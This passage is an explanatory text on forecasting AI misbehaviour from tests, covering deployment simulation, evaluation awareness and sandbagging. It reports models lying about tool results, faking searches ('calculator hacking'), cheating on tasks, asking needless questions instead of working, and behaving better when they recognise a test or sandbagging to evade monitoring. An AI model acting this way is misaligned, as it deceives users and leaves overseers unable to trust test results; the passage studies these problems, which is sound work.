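This holds for every sequence of answers, including one that an adversary chooses. With γ = 0.005, the bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 1.9 points after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the width of the ranges fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage. A version without the adjustment failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage with the adjustment stayed close to 90% throughout.

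Suppose that, unlike the stock market, an adversary is trying to defeat the method. He sees each range and, whenever he can, submits an answer whose true mark lies outside it. The first few ranges all miss, and the nominal rate drops below zero. The method then returns "any mark at all" until the rate has recovered, produces one informative range, misses again, and repeats the cycle. In the long run it misses once in every 20 answers, which is exactly the guaranteed rate, but the range that misses is the only one of the 20 that contains any information.

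*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it concerns only the average over the stream of data. Like the randomised forecaster, the method maintains its long-run error rate by compensating for past errors on later cases. This doesn't make the probability of an error on the next case 5%. An adversary who knows the current range can choose whether the next case falls outside it, and can save the misses for the answers that matter most.

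## Test frequencies compared with behaviour in use

A developer who tests a model before release can later check the test by counting failures in real conversations. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave and then measured how often they did.

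Their method, *deployment simulation*, resembles the 1,000-prompt test on a much larger scale.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions.
4. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
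5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way.

This is neutral selection, because whether the new model will fail on a message doesn't affect whether that message is drawn. OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests use adversarial selection. They consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so their failure rates can't serve directly as forecasts. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence. In real use, such answers made up 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 1,200 times lower.

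The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven involving harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involving conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so even the rates measured in use cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

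The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't fit the new forecasts to the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made deployment simulation look worse.

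### Successes and failures of the forecasts

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation gave the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts gave it in 7.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model scored zero on those prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, neither much better than a coin toss.

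Forecasting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 6.7 or 15. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
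|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21.

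Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with a baseline that assumed no change, using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

The score measures the probability each forecast gave to the observed counts, so large errors about common behaviours dominate it. With 20 categories, one success or failure can decide the comparison. Deployment simulation would win overall if fabricated facts were left out, but would lose by a much wider margin if lying about tools were left out instead.

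Williams and colleagues turned results on the challenging prompts into forecasts of real rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of earlier models. Deployment simulation beat these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, gave *p*-values of 0.64 compared with a forecast of no change and 0.13 compared with the challenging prompts.

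Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where deployment simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8. But this comparison favours their method, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. In the other nine, where its error is smaller, the no-change forecast was more accurate in 6. Nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into.

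Deployment simulation can still be the better choice for a developer who fears a large increase more than a false alarm, even though it isn't more accurate on average. It predicted that lying about tools would triple, and a forecast of no change can't warn of any increase.

The study also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. In a retrospective test, an automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. A search of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. A behaviour with a 0.003% chance of occurring in each conversation would appear about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result is therefore good evidence against new behaviours at least that common, if the search catches everything that appears ten times or more. Williams and colleagues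 assumed that the search is this reliable, and calculator hacking is their one positive example.

### Changed prompts and an unfaithful copy

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations from its own release. Write *A* for its rate of misbehaviour when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Write *B* for its rate when it replays its own, and *C* for its real rate. Then

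*C*/*A* = (*C*/*B*) × (*B*/*A*).

The model and the source of the prompts are the same in *B* and *C*, so *C*/*B* measures the error from the simulated environment. The model and the environment are the same in *A* and *B*, so *B*/*A* measures the error from changed prompts. The two errors can partly cancel out.

For calculator hacking, *C*/*A* is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error left in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

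This was the reverse of what one might expect, since users control the prompts. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. How much the fix helps will remain uncertain until they have made forecasts for further releases.

The environment is hardest to copy for agents, which run programs, edit files and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do these things on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. At first the judge was wrong 11.6%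 of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use and read-only network services.

Changes in the prompts may matter more in future. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. OpenAI therefore suggests using the most recent conversations. But a much more capable model could attract uses that no past conversation contains.

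Tests are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't draw prompts from OpenAI's private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether they could use WildChat instead, the public collection of chatbot conversations used earlier to estimate prevalence. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with the real-world rates.

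The forecasts correlated fairly well with the real rates (0.65), even though WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish behaviours that occur once in 100 replies from those that occur once in 100,000, but too rough for most other purposes. In a related comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64% of the time.

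The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few occasions to lie about a tool.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested what outsiders lose by not seeing a model's written reasoning. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for categories concerning the model's conduct grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

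These results are encouraging for outside auditors, but they come from one company's models. WildChat was collected through ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Only a company with private records can check how well WildChat predicts its own models' behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness and exchangeability

The prompts in deployment simulation come from real users, so they contain few signs of a test. Many other evaluations use invented tasks, which a model may recognise as tests. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. If it affects the model's behaviour, tested cases and real cases are not exchangeable, even when the requests are the same.

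Suppose an assistant fails with probability *a* on cases it takes for tests, and with probability *b* on all others. It takes a share *s* of test cases for tests, and a share *u* of real cases. The failure rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* in the test and *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b* in use. Subtracting one from the other gives

test rate − use rate = (*s* − *u*)(*a* − *b*).

There is no gap if tests are unrecognisable (*s* = *u*) or if recognition makes no difference (*a* = *b*). Otherwise, since *s* is normally larger than *u*, the direction of the gap depends on whether the assistant fails more or less often when it recognises a test. Take two invented assistants with *s* = 80% and *u* = 5%:

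| | Failures on cases taken for tests | Failures on other cases | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.2% | 4.2% | 1% | 4% |
| Assistant B | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.25% |

A and B both fail 1% of the time in the test, but A fails 16 times as often as B in use. An evaluator could treat test cases and real cases as two types, as partial exchangeability allows, but she would then need evidence beyond the test results about how the two failure rates are related.

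Models are good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models guessed "test" too often.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, citing obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, often because a user was trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork. By this measure, deployment simulation makes *s* nearly equal to *u*.

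This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. To measure unprompted recognition, researchers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But a model may react to a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring a model's output would systematically miss this, so counts of such remarks may understate how often models recognise tests.

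### Why six models did worse in a test

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined what agents do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

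Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points between a test about respecting warnings and real cases. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' output mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Hsu and Arnesen matched cases by the decision the agent had to make. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance in the evaluation and on real decisions "that test a comparable distinction". The matching is approximate, as Infobae notes, so a gap could also come from a different mix of cases. For example, agents might respect 90% of clear warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones, whether or not they are being tested. If a fifth of real warnings and three-fifths of test warnings are ambiguous, the agents will respect 80% of warnings in use and 60% in the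 test, a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with evaluation awareness.

An experiment avoids this difficulty by changing only what the agent is told about the test. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly, but telling them a purpose for the test shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false.

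The agents' own guesses followed the same pattern. According to Infobae, agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. Those that thought it was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The wrong guess lowers success because an agent that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it.

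So *a* in the formula is not a single number. If the success rates of 61.3% and 22.8% are really effects of the guess, a test would produce a success rate of about 57% if 90% of agents guessed its purpose correctly and the rest suspected an attack. If only 10% guessed correctly, the rate would be about 27%. If the success rate in use were 50%, the first test would overstate the agents' safety and the second would understate it.

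### The direction of the bias

Other studies have found that models behave better when they recognise a test. In a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, special training reduced covert rule-breaking by two OpenAI models from around 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that recognising a test also reduced such behaviour, so part of the improvement may disappear in use. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) likewise reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when evaluation awareness is removed and decreases when it is added.

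peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a similar experiment on two Anthropic models. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. The added line also does more than announce a test. It says that the test is about behaviour, which gives away something of its purpose, so the result doesn't conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement had no significant effect.

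*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that a model's behaviour varied with the purpose it attributed to a test. In the study, Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities rather than a test of its limits. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model had noticed a test would miss this difference.

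A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities (*sandbagging*) will look less capable than it is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this possibility. A model might sandbag because someone has instructed it to, or to improve its chances of being released or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also says that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that it measures this imperfectly.

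An evaluator therefore needs to know more than that a model recognised a test before raising its estimated failure rate. She needs to know what the model thought the test was for and how it behaves in comparable real cases, both of which may differ between models. In the warnings test, raising the rate because of recognition alone would have made the estimate less accurate for all six models.

A biased test can still be useful for comparing models. In a later summary of the warnings study, OpenAI says that models with better test results also tended to do better in real use. But such comparisons depend on recognition affecting the models in similar ways. A model that cheated in 20% of runs with or without peralice's added line would look worse than Fable 5.2 when the line is included and better when it is left out.

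Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, and OpenAI uses simulated deployment. OpenAI warns that models can still recognise a test from inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

A test can differ from use even if no model recognises it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that has to design a company's security system and believes the job is real. If the company then uses the model for a different part of its security work, the test results may not apply. In the formula, *a* and *b* would each differ between the test and use, so making *s* equal to *u* would not close the gap.

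### Predicting success on a single item

All of these studies compare rates. If the forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools in about 0.2% of replies is used as a single-case probability, it assigns the same risk to a reply that depends on five tools as to a reply that uses none.

Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a more detailed approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, and had a language model rate each test item on all of them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A statistical program then learns from past results how the 18 ratings relate to success, and estimates the probability of success on each new item.

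Suppose an assistant's ability in logical reasoning is at level 4. A request to rename a variable might be at level 1, and a request to find a bug that appears only when two programs run at once might be at level 5. Both are coding prompts, so the 1,000-prompt test would give both a 4% risk of failure, while the scales would give the second a much higher risk.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. The demand ratings predicted success on individual items better than methods that worked directly from an item's text, and the advantage was largest for tasks and benchmarks that the program had not been trained on. Results on unfamiliar tasks matter more for predicting behaviour in use, because real prompts seldom come from a benchmark.

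The method still relies on a reference class, which now consists of items with similar demands instead of items on the same topic. This may help with the Portuguese coding question, because English coding prompts with the same demands become evidence about it. But if no scale records a prompt's language, a Portuguese prompt and its English translation will get nearly the same probability, even if the assistant is weaker in Portuguese. The scales also measure an item's difficulty. An agent that ignores a warning because it suspects a trick may find the task easy, so its failure would not show up as a lack of ability.
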